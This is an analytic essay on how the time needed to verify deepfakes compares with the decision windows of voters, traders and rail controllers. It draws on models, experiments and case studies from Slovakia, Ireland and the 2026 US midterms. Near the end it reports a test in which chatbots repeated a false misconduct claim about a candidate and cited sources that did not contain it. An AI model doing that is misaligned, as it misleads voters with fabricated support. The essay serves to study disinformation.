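# When verifying synthetic media takes longer than the decision it could sway

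## What has to be checked, and how much time there is

Synthetic media are audio recordings, images or videos that artificial intelligence (AI) has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they never said or did. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) applies the word more broadly, to any AI-assisted media that can give a credible false impression of who did what, when or where. There is no sharp line between harmless edits and deceptive ones. Cropping a photograph or correcting its colours doesn't change the event it shows. Erasing a protester's banner changes the impression the event gives, and a cloned voice or swapped face can attribute invented words or actions to someone.

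Gazis and colleagues point out that synthetic media costs less to make than to authenticate. That difference matters most when somebody has to decide soon. Voters must decide by polling day, traders before the price moves, and a railway controller may have to decide before a train reaches the bridge shown in a picture. If a fake appears shortly before the decision, the full truth may come out only after the decision has been made.

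Most of the falsehoods that fact-checkers deal with do not involve AI. *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026), from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) and its network of fact-checkers, counted 1,361 fact-checking articles for June 2026, of which 210, or 15%, concerned content that AI had made or altered. EDMO attributed that month's rise mainly to AI-made clips of football fans at the men's World Cup, which probably did not bear on any urgent decision. EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026) lists five false stories as the most widespread. One consisted of AI-made content about floods in Nepal and Tibet, one combined AI-made and misleading content, and three were described as misleading, with no mention of AI. Such counts depend on what fact-checkers choose to examine, so they are only a rough guide to what circulates.

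### Three questions about one file

Anyone checking a suspicious picture or recording has to establish separately whether AI made or altered the file, whether the depicted event happened, and whether the claim attached to the file is true.

The answers can differ. US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026 and took him to the United States. A picture soon spread of Maduro leaving a plane between guards in military fatigues. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, concluded that AI had made the picture. So the file was AI-made and the claim that it showed Maduro in custody was false, but he really was in American custody. Viewers who knew that the seizure was real had, if anything, more reason to accept the picture as real.

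Earlier that week, Full Fact had checked a video shared as footage of the American strikes on Venezuela and found that it dated from 2024. The strikes were real, but no test for AI could have settled the case, because the video predated them regardless of how it was made. Chopra (2026), reporting for the news agency AFP, found that AI fakes and recycled images of this sort together drew millions of views. In EBU's *Dispatch*, the European Broadcasting Union's fact-checkers concluded that the first photograph of a major news event is now more likely to be fake than real, although one raid is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

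An honest label does not settle the matter either. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, describe a video of a bridge collapsing in the Chinese city of Chongqing. The post labelled the video as AI-generated, but the authorities still detained its publisher because the emergency was invented. A checker can learn even less from the absence of a label or watermark (a signal placed in generated media so that software can later recognise it), because the file may come from a camera, from a generator that adds no watermark, or from a copy that has lost its watermark. Only some versions of the Maduro picture still carried Google's watermark.

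Which question matters depends on who is deciding. A railway controller needs to know whether the bridge is standing, and an engineer at the bridge can answer that without looking at the photograph. With a recording of a candidate talking privately, there may be nothing else to inspect, so verification depends largely on the file itself.

### From posting to correction

Six things have to happen before a fake's audience is better informed, and the Maduro picture illustrates most of them.

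1. Somebody posts the item. An account on X said that it was behind the earliest version Full Fact could find, and that it had used AI.
2. Somebody able to check the item discovers it and decides that it deserves the effort.
3. Checkers analyse it. Full Fact ran several versions through Google's reverse image search, consulted two specialists in digital forensics and compared the picture with genuine footage of Maduro's arrival, in which the escorts wore black jackets.
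4. A trustworthy party publishes a finding.
5. A platform acts on it by removing, labelling or limiting the item. Full Fact rated the picture "altered" under a scheme for checking content on Facebook.
6. People who saw the fake see the correction, and see it before they decide.

The order is not fixed. A platform may limit an item after a user reports it, before anyone has published a finding, and an official denial can air on the evening news without a platform's involvement.

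The *decision window* is the time from a fake's first appearance until the people concerned can no longer change the decision it could sway. *Verification time* is the time from that first appearance until a trustworthy party publishes a finding that the item is genuine or fake. It includes the time before anyone notices the item, so a clip that goes unnoticed for ten hours and then takes one hour to debunk has a verification time of eleven hours. *Response time* is the time from a report or finding until a platform removes, labels or limits the item. *Correction reach* is the share of the fake's viewers who see the correction before they decide.

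The definition should include findings that an item is genuine because dismissing real media as fake also does harm. A politician caught on a real recording can call it a deepfake, and people may believe the denial until checkers report back. Researchers call the benefit of such a denial the liar's dividend.

A finding can arrive well before the decision and still fail because too few people see it. Suppose that a fake appears 36 hours before the polls close and a fact-checker exposes it six hours later, leaving 30 hours. If only 2% of the fake's audience visits the website that carries the finding, the other 98% will vote without having seen it. Corrections attached to the post itself should reach more of its audience, but they can be slow. One example is Community Notes, which users of X write and rate. For misleading health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median wait of 10.4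 hours for a first note, and another 7.2 hours before the note gets a verdict.

### Minutes, hours, days

Markets leave the least time for checking. In May 2023 a synthetic picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread across social media, and share prices dipped briefly before official denials took hold. Wu and colleagues say only that the picture and the dip coincided, but anyone who sold because of the picture had decided within minutes. A trader can reverse a sale by buying back, but only at the current price.

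In an emergency, people often have to act before they can check a picture, because it might be real. After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook north-west England one night in December 2025, a photograph circulated that appeared to show major damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, stopped services across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The photograph was fake and the bridge was sound. Stopping the trains was reversible and probably right given what the controllers knew, but 32 passenger and freight services ran late because of the time the inspection took.

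Elections allow hours or days for verification, as with the audio recording that spread in Slovakia in the last days before its 2023 parliamentary election. For people who vote early or by post, that time ends when they cast their ballots, which may be well before the polls close. In the 2024 US presidential election, only around a third of voters cast their ballots in person on Election Day, according to the Pew Research Center.

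Early voting in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gives an idea of the scale. *Map shows states with most early voters so far* (Gibbs, 2026) used counts from the University of Florida's Election Lab to report over 28 million ballots by Monday 26 October. *Democrats leading in ballots as early voting surges to midterms record* (Cameron, 2026) put the figure at 49.6 million by that Friday evening, equal to about 46% of the whole vote in the 2022 House elections. So some 21 million decision windows closed in under a week, with four days left before Election Day.

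A fake that first appeared on that Friday evening could not affect the 49.6 million ballots already cast. But if a fake appeared on the Monday and fact-checkers exposed it on the Friday, it had four days to influence people who voted before the correction.

Most of those voters could not change their ballots, though some countries allow it. In Sweden, early voting opens 18 days before election day, and the Swedish Election Authority's *When can I vote early?* (2026) explains that early voters may vote again at their local polling place on election day, with only the latest vote counting. According to the election website Valimised.ee, Estonians who vote online can change their vote as often as they like until Saturday evening and, since 2021, have been able to replace it with a paper ballot on election Sunday. These voters can act on a correction until voting ends, if it reaches them and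 they care enough to vote again.

### A simple model

How much does an hour's delay cost? That depends on how quickly the fake finds its audience. Suppose that its views accumulate with a half-life *h*, meaning that half of all the views it will ever get come in the first *h* hours, half of the remainder in the next *h* hours, and so on. The share of eventual views reached by time *t* is then

share seen = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

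With an assumed half-life of 3 hours, the fake gets 50% of its views in the first 3 hours, 75% in the first 6 and about 94% in the first 12. A label added after 6 hours can warn only the last quarter of the audience before they see the fake. Everyone else has to come across the correction separately.

Three hours is an assumption, and measured half-lives vary widely. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) repeatedly recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets over eleven hours and again after a day. They found a median half-life of 79.5 minutes and a mean of 131.6. The median item in the data behind *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020) lasted longer, taking about three days to collect 95% of its views, which would mean a half-life of nearly 17 hours under the formula.

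The shape of the curve is also a simplification. *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* reports that new views, added up over many items, fall roughly exponentially over several days, as the formula requires. Individual tweets follow this pattern less closely, and Pfeffer and colleagues fitted their view counts with logarithmic and S-shaped curves. In a separate sample, they found that views typically grew 3.75-fold between the first 20 minutes and the end of the day, so roughly 27% had come in those 20 minutes. With their median half-life, the formula gives 16%. *Toward Maximizing the Visibility of Content in Social Media Brand Pages* (2019) reports that posts on Facebook pages drew about 34% of their reactions in the first hour and 84% within a day. With a half-life that fits the first hour, the formula would put practically all the reactions within that day.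 Real posts can therefore have both a faster start and a longer tail than the formula gives, and a fake that people keep copying and reposting may have several bursts of views.

The second formula concerns the people who are still misled when the deadline comes:

still misled = N × b × (1 − r × p)

*N* is the number of people who saw the fake before the deadline, *b* the share of them who believed it, *r* the correction reach, and *p* the share of those reached whom the correction persuades. So *N* × *b* people believed the fake, and the correction persuades a fraction *r* × *p* of them. This assumes that believers are as likely as anyone else to see the correction, which is optimistic if they follow different accounts from the people who share fact-checks.

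Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a fake would eventually reach 1,000,000 people, its views have a half-life of 3 hours (treating each view as a new person), and the deadline falls 12 hours after posting. By the deadline, 937,500 people have seen it. If 30% of them believe it, 281,250 people are misled. If a correction reaches 20% of those believers and persuades half of the people it reaches, 10% of the believers change their minds and 253,125 are still misled.

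| What changes | Saw the fake by the deadline | Still misled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 937,500 | 253,125 |
| Correction reach rises from 20% to 40% | 937,500 | 225,000 |
| Correction reach rises from 20% to 80% | 937,500 | 168,750 |
| Platform stops all copies after 6 hours | 750,000 | 202,500 |
| Platform stops all copies after 3 hours | 500,000 | 135,000 |

With these numbers, stopping the fake after three hours leaves fewer people misled than quadrupling the reach of the correction, but that ranking depends on the numbers chosen. If the correction persuaded 90% of the people it reached instead of half, a reach of 80% would leave 78,750 people misled, far fewer than the three-hour stop would.

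Much depends on *p*, which depends partly on who makes the correction. *Angry but Accurate* (2026) cites earlier research finding that corrections by ordinary users lowered false beliefs in randomised trials, and that people accept a correction far more readily from someone they have social ties with than from a stranger. The older fear that repeated corrections would generally entrench the false belief has mostly not held up in replications. It seems safe to treat *p* as positive on average, though probably not as one fixed number for a whole electorate.

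The formula counts mistaken people, not changed decisions. Many people who believe a fake about a candidate were never going to vote for that candidate. Where voting is spread over weeks, each day's voters need a separate calculation, with their own *N* and *r*, because someone who voted on Monday and saw the correction on Tuesday was still misled when they voted, even though a platform's statistics count them as reached.

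## Why false material appears late, and what an audience should infer

Anyone who holds a fake back until the last days of a campaign cannot sway people who have already voted, but leaves checkers less time before everyone else votes. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2018, *Review of Economic Studies*) models this choice. The paper is about political scandals in general, not AI, but most of its reasoning applies to a forged recording.

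### Credibility against scrutiny

The model is a game between someone who opposes a candidate and the median voter, whose choice decides the election. The opponent may obtain damaging material at a random moment in the campaign, and can then release it at once, later, or never. The opponent knows whether the scandal is real or fake, but the voter doesn't. The voter also can't tell whether the opponent is holding any material, or for how long.

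A scandal is "real" here if further scrutiny would probably show that the candidate is unfit for office, and "fake" if scrutiny would probably clear the candidate. So an authentic document can give rise to a fake scandal, though a fabricated recording of an innocent candidate is a more obvious example.

After an opponent releases a scandal, evidence about whether it is real gradually reaches the voter until election day, so an earlier release gives the voter more evidence. The opponent cares only about how likely the voter thinks it is on election day that the candidate is unfit. Every opponent therefore wants the voter to take the story seriously when it comes out, but scrutiny helps an opponent whose scandal is real and hurts one whose scandal is fake. Early release signals confidence because it exposes the material to scrutiny that only a real scandal is likely to survive.

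Two patterns of release cannot last. If every opponent released material on receiving it, voters could not use the date to judge whether it was fake, so an opponent with a fake could avoid scrutiny by waiting, without losing credibility. If fakes came out only in the final week, voters would fully trust anything released just before that week, so an opponent with a fake would gain by releasing it a few days earlier.

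In the equilibrium Gratton and colleagues single out, opponents release real scandals as soon as they have them. Opponents with fakes tend to wait, and some never release them at all. Releasing a fake earlier makes it more credible but also more likely to be exposed, and the two effects exactly offset each other. The ratio of fake to real releases keeps rising until the election.

One version of the model gives exact numbers. In it, scrutiny can conclusively debunk a fake but can never prove a scandal real. For an illustration, Gratton and colleagues take a voter who starts out 50% sure that the candidate is unfit. Material arrives at an average rate of one item per campaign, and a fake that is public for the whole campaign has an 86% chance of exposure. Their formulas then give these beliefs at the moment of release:

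| Share of the campaign already over | Voter's belief that the candidate is unfit |
|---|---|
| Less than 46% | 100% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 75% | 43% |
| 90% | 37% |
| 100% | 34% |

If nothing comes out, the voter also ends up at 34%, so a release at the last moment achieves no more than silence. Fewer than half of the opponents who obtain a fake ever use it, because exposure would convince the voter that the candidate is fit. In this model, faster debunking deters some opponents from releasing fakes and makes others wait until closer to the deadline.

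### Fifteen scandals and several hundred share offerings

Gratton and colleagues tested the prediction on scandals from the first terms of five US presidents who ran for re-election between 1980 and 2004, dating each scandal by its first mention in the *Washington Post*. They coded a scandal as real if later evidence confirmed damaging conduct by the president or close associates, and as fake if, for example, everyone involved was cleared. Most of the fake scandals broke in the three months before the election, while the real ones were spread across the term.

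However, there were only 15 scandals. If real and fake scandals followed the same timing, a difference this large would appear with a probability of 0.114, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. For the ten scandals in the last 60 weeks, the probability was 0.003, but recoding one or two of them could change that figure considerably.

In their second test, Gratton and colleagues studied companies selling shares to the public for the first time. A company has some control over how long investors can study its prospectus between the announcement and the first day of trading, and the model predicts that weaker companies will allow less time. The researchers compared American offerings from 1983 to 2016 that later beat the market with those that lagged it. They rejected the hypothesis that both groups had chosen the same gaps, whether performance was measured over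 three years (529 offerings, p = 0.001) or five (403 offerings, p < 0.001). The ordering that the model predicts was consistent with the five-year data (p = 0.361), but they rejected it on the three-year data. They also concede that weak companies may have had less time available, with no wish to avoid scrutiny.

So the model has some support, more from shares than from scandals, and none of it comes from synthetic media.

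### How much should a late date count?

In *Vital Signs*, a newspaper-style account of the research, Holden (2020) writes that voters might rationally assume a scandal is more likely to be fake the closer it breaks to election day. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of that increase.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a voter who ignores the date gives a clip a 50% chance of being genuine. Suppose also that 10% of genuine clips and 40% of fabricated ones surface in the last two days before the vote. For a clip that surfaces in those two days,

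P(genuine, given late) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%

The same sum is easier to picture with 1,000 clips:

| | Genuine | Fabricated | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaced earlier | 450 | 300 | 60% |
| Surfaced in the last two days | 50 | 200 | 20% |

With these figures, a clip's late appearance divides the odds that it is genuine by four, whatever the starting odds. If the clip comes from a newspaper with a good record and the voter starts at 90%, the odds fall from 9:1 to 9:4, which still leaves about a 69% chance that it is genuine. The result is also sensitive to the guesses. If 30% of genuine clips surfaced late instead of 10%, the earlier 20% chance that the clip is genuine would become 43%.

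If voters began to dismiss late clips routinely, some forgers would post earlier. A smaller share of forgeries would then appear late, so lateness would be weaker evidence that a clip is false.

Genuine items also have to be compared with fabricated ones of the same kind. After an earthquake, real and fake photographs of damage both appear within minutes, so a railway controller can't use timing to tell them apart. Lateness is informative when somebody could have released the item sooner. If a recording of a meeting surfaces two days before a vote, the audience has reason to ask where it has been if the meeting was held last spring, but not if it was held the night before.

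### Do real audiences and forgers behave this way?

People may not discount late material at all. In June 2025, days before a convention of the Oklahoma Democratic Party, the Tulsa news site The Black Wall Street Times published an "audio leak" in which state representative John Waldron, a candidate in the party's vote, seemed to disparage Black leaders. The site later retracted the story after forensic analysis showed that the audio was an AI fake (The Black Wall Street Times, 2025). The timing had not deterred even an editor, whose job includes asking why a leak arrives when it does.

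The way voters remember scandals may even help the forger. Pereira and Waterbury (2019), in *Do Voters Discount Political Scandals over Time?*, argue that voters give less weight to older scandals, much as they judge a government by the recent economy. A late fake would then carry more weight because it is recent, even if its timing made it less credible. The political scientist Shana Gadarian, quoted in Syracuse University's *Can an "October surprise" still influence voters?* (2022), called the evidence on scandals mixed and pointed out that many people pay no attention to politics. People who don't consider why a story broke when it did won't discount it for its timing.

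The model also assumes that a fake does harm only to the extent that voters believe it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which manipulated clips reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 participants in which fake scandal videos damaged an innocent politician, whether they were made with AI or with simpler editing. Text-only fakes did not, and fact-checks reduced the damage. If a video hurts its target even when viewers doubt it, a forger loses less by releasing it at a suspicious moment.

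An anonymous forger is a harder case for the theory. Like the forger, the model's opponent has no reputation to lose, since the game is played once. The opponent holds back because a debunked scandal leaves the voter convinced that the candidate is fit. When a deepfake from an unknown account is debunked, the voter probably learns only that the clip was false and returns to their earlier opinion. The forger then risks little by releasing it and can follow it with several more, whereas the model's opponent has only one item. Real campaigns could therefore see many more late fakes than the model predicts.

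Other models give different time patterns. *Waiting for Fake News* (2023) models a decision-maker who waits for news that an interested party may fake. In this model, the news's credibility collapses at a first, soft deadline, then gradually recovers, and is complete again at a final deadline. Later news is less believable only in certain situations, so an audience should check whether its own situation is one of them.

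Genuine material arrives late too. Eleven days before the 2016 US presidential election, FBI director James Comey announced by letter that the bureau was reopening its investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He wrote that he had been briefed on the material only the day before, while critics said the FBI had held the emails for weeks. A month before the same election, the *Washington Post* released an 11-year-old video of Donald Trump talking crudely about women, which the paper says it had obtained only hours earlier. Both the letter and the video were authentic. In each case, voters could see that the timing suited one candidate, but they had little way to find out whether anyone had planned it.

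Trump dismissed the video as "locker-room banter". A politician in that position today might call it a deepfake and hope for a liar's dividend.

### Calling a genuine recording fake

The term liar's dividend comes from the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. The denial need not come from the person on the recording. *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* points out that supporters can spread doubt about evidence they dislike. A deadline helps them because a false denial only has to hold up until the polls close, and they can cite the recording's suspicious timing as a plausible-sounding reason to doubt it.

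*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), published in the *American Political Science Review*, reports five survey experiments on whether such denials work. The experiments ran between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some participants in two of the experiments watched the video, and the rest read about the scandal. In four experiments, the politician then either gave no response or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. Those who made the false claim either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, or blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally round. Participants then rated their willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

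The first experiment and its replication 21 months later allow a direct comparison of text and video. The figures are gains in support over giving no response, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely participants' answers varied):

| False claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can tell what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | no clear gain | no clear gain |
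| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | no clear gain | 0.14 |

Across all four experiments, the gains for text averaged 0.17 and 0.21. In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. The share was 32% to 34% among those who saw a false claim in response. The claims also won over some supporters of the other party.

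The wording of the denials may partly explain the contrast with video, since the politician called the video a deepfake but only denied that the written story was true. Denial clearly helped against video only once, just after the 2022 elections, when party feeling was high and only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in the first experiment. Schiff and colleagues could not say which of these factors mattered. They also did not test audio on its own. A denial might work better against audio than against video, because a voice recording gives listeners no face or setting to judge by.

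In the remaining experiments, which all used written scandals, claiming misinformation beat apologising by 0.10 standard deviations but beat a plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be chance. These results therefore don't show that deepfakes have given politicians a much better excuse than "I never said that", which was always available. Belief in the scandal fell clearly only in the last experiment, which asked whether the politician "really said" the words. There, 44% believed so after no response, compared with 35% or 36% after a false claim of misinformation. Trust in the media was no lower after these claims than after no response. *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, a summary of the research, adds that fact-checking eliminated the gain in another experiment, though there may be no time for it before a vote.

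A later test found a much larger effect for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. Participants were told that the politician was allegedly drunk, then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. The two politicians' ratings for leadership ability were about one standard deviation higher after the false claim (4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale) than after the apology (2.97 and 3.01).

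However, the comparison is biased in favor of lying, because an apology for being drunk at work confirms the accusation. No group saw the clip without a response, so the difference may owe as much to the harm of confessing as to the benefit of lying. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that participants' belief that the video was fake accounts for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference, though the false claim still made them more likely to think the video had been manipulated. The participants knew little about these politicians, and denial plausibly works better when viewers have never seen the footage, as with a clip that surfaces two days before a vote.

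Outside the laboratory, audiences can reject a denial. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had produced a leaked recording of him and two others, but investigators found it authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked replies on X and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of his claim and 1.9% expressed trust. Many users argued that AI could not yet manage the insider jokes, local slang and overlapping voices, an argument that weakens as voice generators improve. Others cited Ardol's reputation. Popular replies are a poor sample of public opinion, and a disliked politician who was telling the truth about a forgery might have met the same disbelief.

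### What it costs to distrust everything late

In the example of 1,000 clips, a voter who rejects everything from the last two days avoids 200 fakes but also dismisses 50 genuine clips. This is worthwhile if both errors are equally bad, but not if wrongly dismissing a genuine clip is more than four times as bad as believing a fake. That might be the case when the clip shows a candidate taking a bribe and the term of office is five years.

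People would also change their behaviour if they knew about such a rule. Politicians who learned of a damaging recording would only have to delay its release until the last two days, perhaps with legal threats. A newspaper that received such a recording a week before the vote would have a reason to publish before it had finished checking. In both cases the rule would penalise the care that distinguishes a reliable source from a forger.

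Broad suspicion also helps people in power. After riots in France on 17 October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of amplifying AI-generated imagery. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) objects that he did not identify the images. Recordings of real violence had been circulating alongside fabricated pictures, so the accusation may well have been true of some images. But nobody can check a claim about unidentified images, and such a claim also casts doubt on the authentic recordings.

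In a war or a disaster, people may need genuine material immediately. In 2023, amid rumours that Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, the paramilitary leader commanding one side in Sudan's civil war, was dead, an account in his name posted an audio message, and users speculated that it was AI-generated. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, a forensic analysis arranged by the human rights organisation Witness found the recording very likely authentic. Until then, anyone who distrusted such material as a rule would have ignored good evidence that he was alive.

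## Fakes in the last days before a vote

### Slovakia, September 2023

Slovakia elected a new parliament on Saturday 30 September 2023. Two days earlier, a video lasting two minutes and 13 seconds began to circulate, with audio of a conversation played over two still photographs. The voices resembled those of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative reporter at the newspaper Denník N. Šimečka seemed to talk about buying votes in Roma settlements and paying Tódová untraceably. The conversation never took place, and an unidentified forger had used AI to imitate both voices.

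The International Press Institute (IPI), a press-freedom group, and the German newspaper taz later reconstructed how the video spread that Thursday. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) adds when AFP's fact-checkers started work, in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*.

| Time on 28 September | What happened | Time since the first public post |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04 | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata | |
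| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, posts it on Telegram | 0 |
| 15:05 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook, where it finds its largest audience | 3 h |
| About 15:20 | A Facebook user sends Tódová the link | 3 h 15 min |
| 15:45 | AFP starts checking | 3 h 40 min |
| 15:58 | Denník N posts a short statement that the video is a hoax | 3 h 53 min |
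| 16:41 | The police warn of manipulated recordings connected with the election | 4 h 36 min |
| 21:51 | AFP publishes its analysis | 9 h 46 min |
| 22:47 | Denník N publishes a longer statement, with comment from the interior ministry | 10 h 42 min |

Harabin had forwarded the video from a private account, so it may have circulated in closed groups before 12:05.

The verification time depends on which source a voter would have trusted. Denník N's denial was correct and took less than four hours, but the paper was defending its own reporter, and anyone inclined to believe the recording would have expected a denial. AFP, which had no such stake, published its analysis nearly ten hours after the first public post, and more than a third of that time passed before its checkers started. AFP still published 33 hours before the polls opened at 7 a.m. on Saturday.

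Getting the finding to voters was harder. A 48-hour moratorium had begun that morning, during which Slovak media may not report on the election and politicians may not comment on it publicly. Denník N, AFP and the police still published corrections, and Šimečka and Tódová quickly denied that the recording was authentic. The moratorium probably kept some news programmes from covering the story, though nobody seems to have measured how much coverage it prevented. Harabin and Marček, both politicians, posted the fake during the moratorium.

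The video also remained easy to find. Facebook labelled it as fake after AFP's analysis, when Marček's posts had been up for almost seven hours. If those posts gathered views with a half-life of three hours, 79% of their eventual audience had seen them by then. Slovakia's media regulator alerted several platforms, and Kőváry Sólymos reports that they blocked or deleted copies, but Marček's labelled post was still on his profile in November. Telegram left the video up. Other people had been sending it by chain email since about four o'clock on the Thursday, and those copies did not carry Facebook's label.

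Ján Hargaš, who dealt with disinformation for Progressive Slovakia, told IPI and taz: "The damage is done within a few hours; the reaction takes days." In this case the first reactions also took only hours, so his complaint applies better to removal, because a video that one platform blocks can keep spreading on another. His party was also dealing with a second fake, in which Šimečka seemed to promise a higher beer tax.

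Robert Fico's party Smer, which wanted to end military aid to Ukraine, won the election with 22.9% of the vote. Progressive Slovakia came second with just under 18%.

### Ireland, October 2025

Ireland voted for a president on Friday 24 October 2025. Three days earlier, a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI posted a fake bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ. In it, an imitation of the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. An imitation of Connolly then confirmed this in front of an invented crowd, and an imitation of RTÉ's political correspondent said that the election was cancelled and that Connolly's rival Heather Humphreys would automatically become president.

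This was much easier to refute than the Slovak recording of a private conversation, since Connolly only had to say that she was still running. But the claim wasn't absurd, because another candidate, Jim Gavin, had stopped campaigning earlier that month, although his name was still on the ballot.

The Irish Times reported that the clip was online for almost 12 hours and drew almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed the account on the Wednesday, after the *Irish Independent* contacted the company. A figure of 160,000 views is also cited for the Irish case, but it covers a series of videos and is a poor guide to how many people saw the withdrawal clip.

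Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, gave a more cheerful account to a parliamentary committee the following month. In RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*, he says that his office caught the video "within minutes of it appearing online" and that the system worked with Meta. Both accounts can be true if the commission noticed the clip at once and removal took the rest of the 12 hours. In that case, nearly all of the delay was response time. Neither outlet gives the time at which anyone first reported the clip to Meta, so the exact split is unknown. (How platforms performed across the whole Irish campaign is a separate matter.)

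Connolly led the last Irish Times poll by 38% to 20% and won with about 914,000 first-preference votes to Humphreys's 425,000, a margin of some 489,000. Even if each of the 160,000 views had come from a different Connolly supporter who then stayed at home, she would still have won easily. Because of the size of the margin, rather than the speed of the correction, Ireland is one of the few places where somebody can say with confidence that the fake did not decide the election.

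### New Hampshire, Buenos Aires and Bangladesh

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated phone call in a clone of President Joe Biden's voice. It urged Democrats to save their vote for November, falsely implying that they couldn't vote in both elections. The state attorney general's office announced the next day that the voice appeared to be artificial. Because the message was a phone call, there was no post to label or delete, and a correction could reach the recipients only through the news or another call. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate.

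On the evening of 17 May 2025, with voting for the Buenos Aires city legislature due to start the next morning, a video appeared on X. It seemed to show former president Mauricio Macri withdrawing his party's leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and asking her supporters to vote for Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party. Macri denounced the video as a fake that night, and the city's electoral court ordered X to take it down.

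Adorni came first with about 30%, ahead of Leandro Santoro on 27% and Lospennato on 16%. For the fake to have given Adorni first place, around 15% of the people who would otherwise have voted for Lospennato must have switched to him because of it. That would be a remarkably large effect for a video released the evening before the vote, but nobody has the data to rule it out. Coming first also mattered less than the headlines suggested, because the city fills its legislature by proportional representation and gives no bonus for first place.

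Bangladesh held a general election on 12 February 2026, which the Bangladesh Nationalist Party won. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, describes several AI-generated videos that Facebook users shared in the final days before the vote. One showed a retired Pakistani officer telling voters to boycott the party Jamaat-e-Islami, and another showed two police officers accusing candidates of financial crimes. Other fabricated videos included claims that the election commission had filled ballot boxes in advance. The Bangladeshi fact-checkers at Rumor Scanner identified the videos of the retired officer and the police as AI-generated, but people still came across them among ordinary election news with no sign that they were fake. Graphika does not say when the videos were posted or identified as fake, so this case cannot show how long verification took.

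### The American midterms of 2026

The most prominent late fakes of the 2026 midterm campaign appeared two weeks before Election Day. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted two videos that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of sexual misconduct. One showed a supposed former student speaking to the camera.

NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) gives the clearest description of the first two days. The account that posted the videos was a month old and had few followers. Fifteen accounts shared the post immediately, all of which the disinformation researcher Darren Linvill identified as bots. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts then shared those posts in replies to politicians and journalists. The intelligence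 company Alethea counted roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours. By late Wednesday, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts.

There was a quiet half-day in which removing one obscure account might have prevented most of the spread. To do that, somebody would have had to pick out its post on the Tuesday from an enormous number of others by accounts that nobody follows.

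The first denials came within about two days. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), a strongly partisan newsletter, reports that the man whose name and picture the forgers used told the fact-checking site Lead Stories that the person in the video was "not me". It also reports that on the Wednesday Graphika attributed the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar accusation against the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz in 2024. Linvill made the same attribution.

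Voters who tried to check the story could be worse off than those who ignored it. Jessica Brandt, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked several chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI summaries repeated the false claim, and the summaries cited pages that didn't mention it. Brandt thinks the chatbots had little except the false material to draw on because reliable outlets had not yet published enough about the claim. If she's right, chatbots are most likely to mislead voters before a finding appears.

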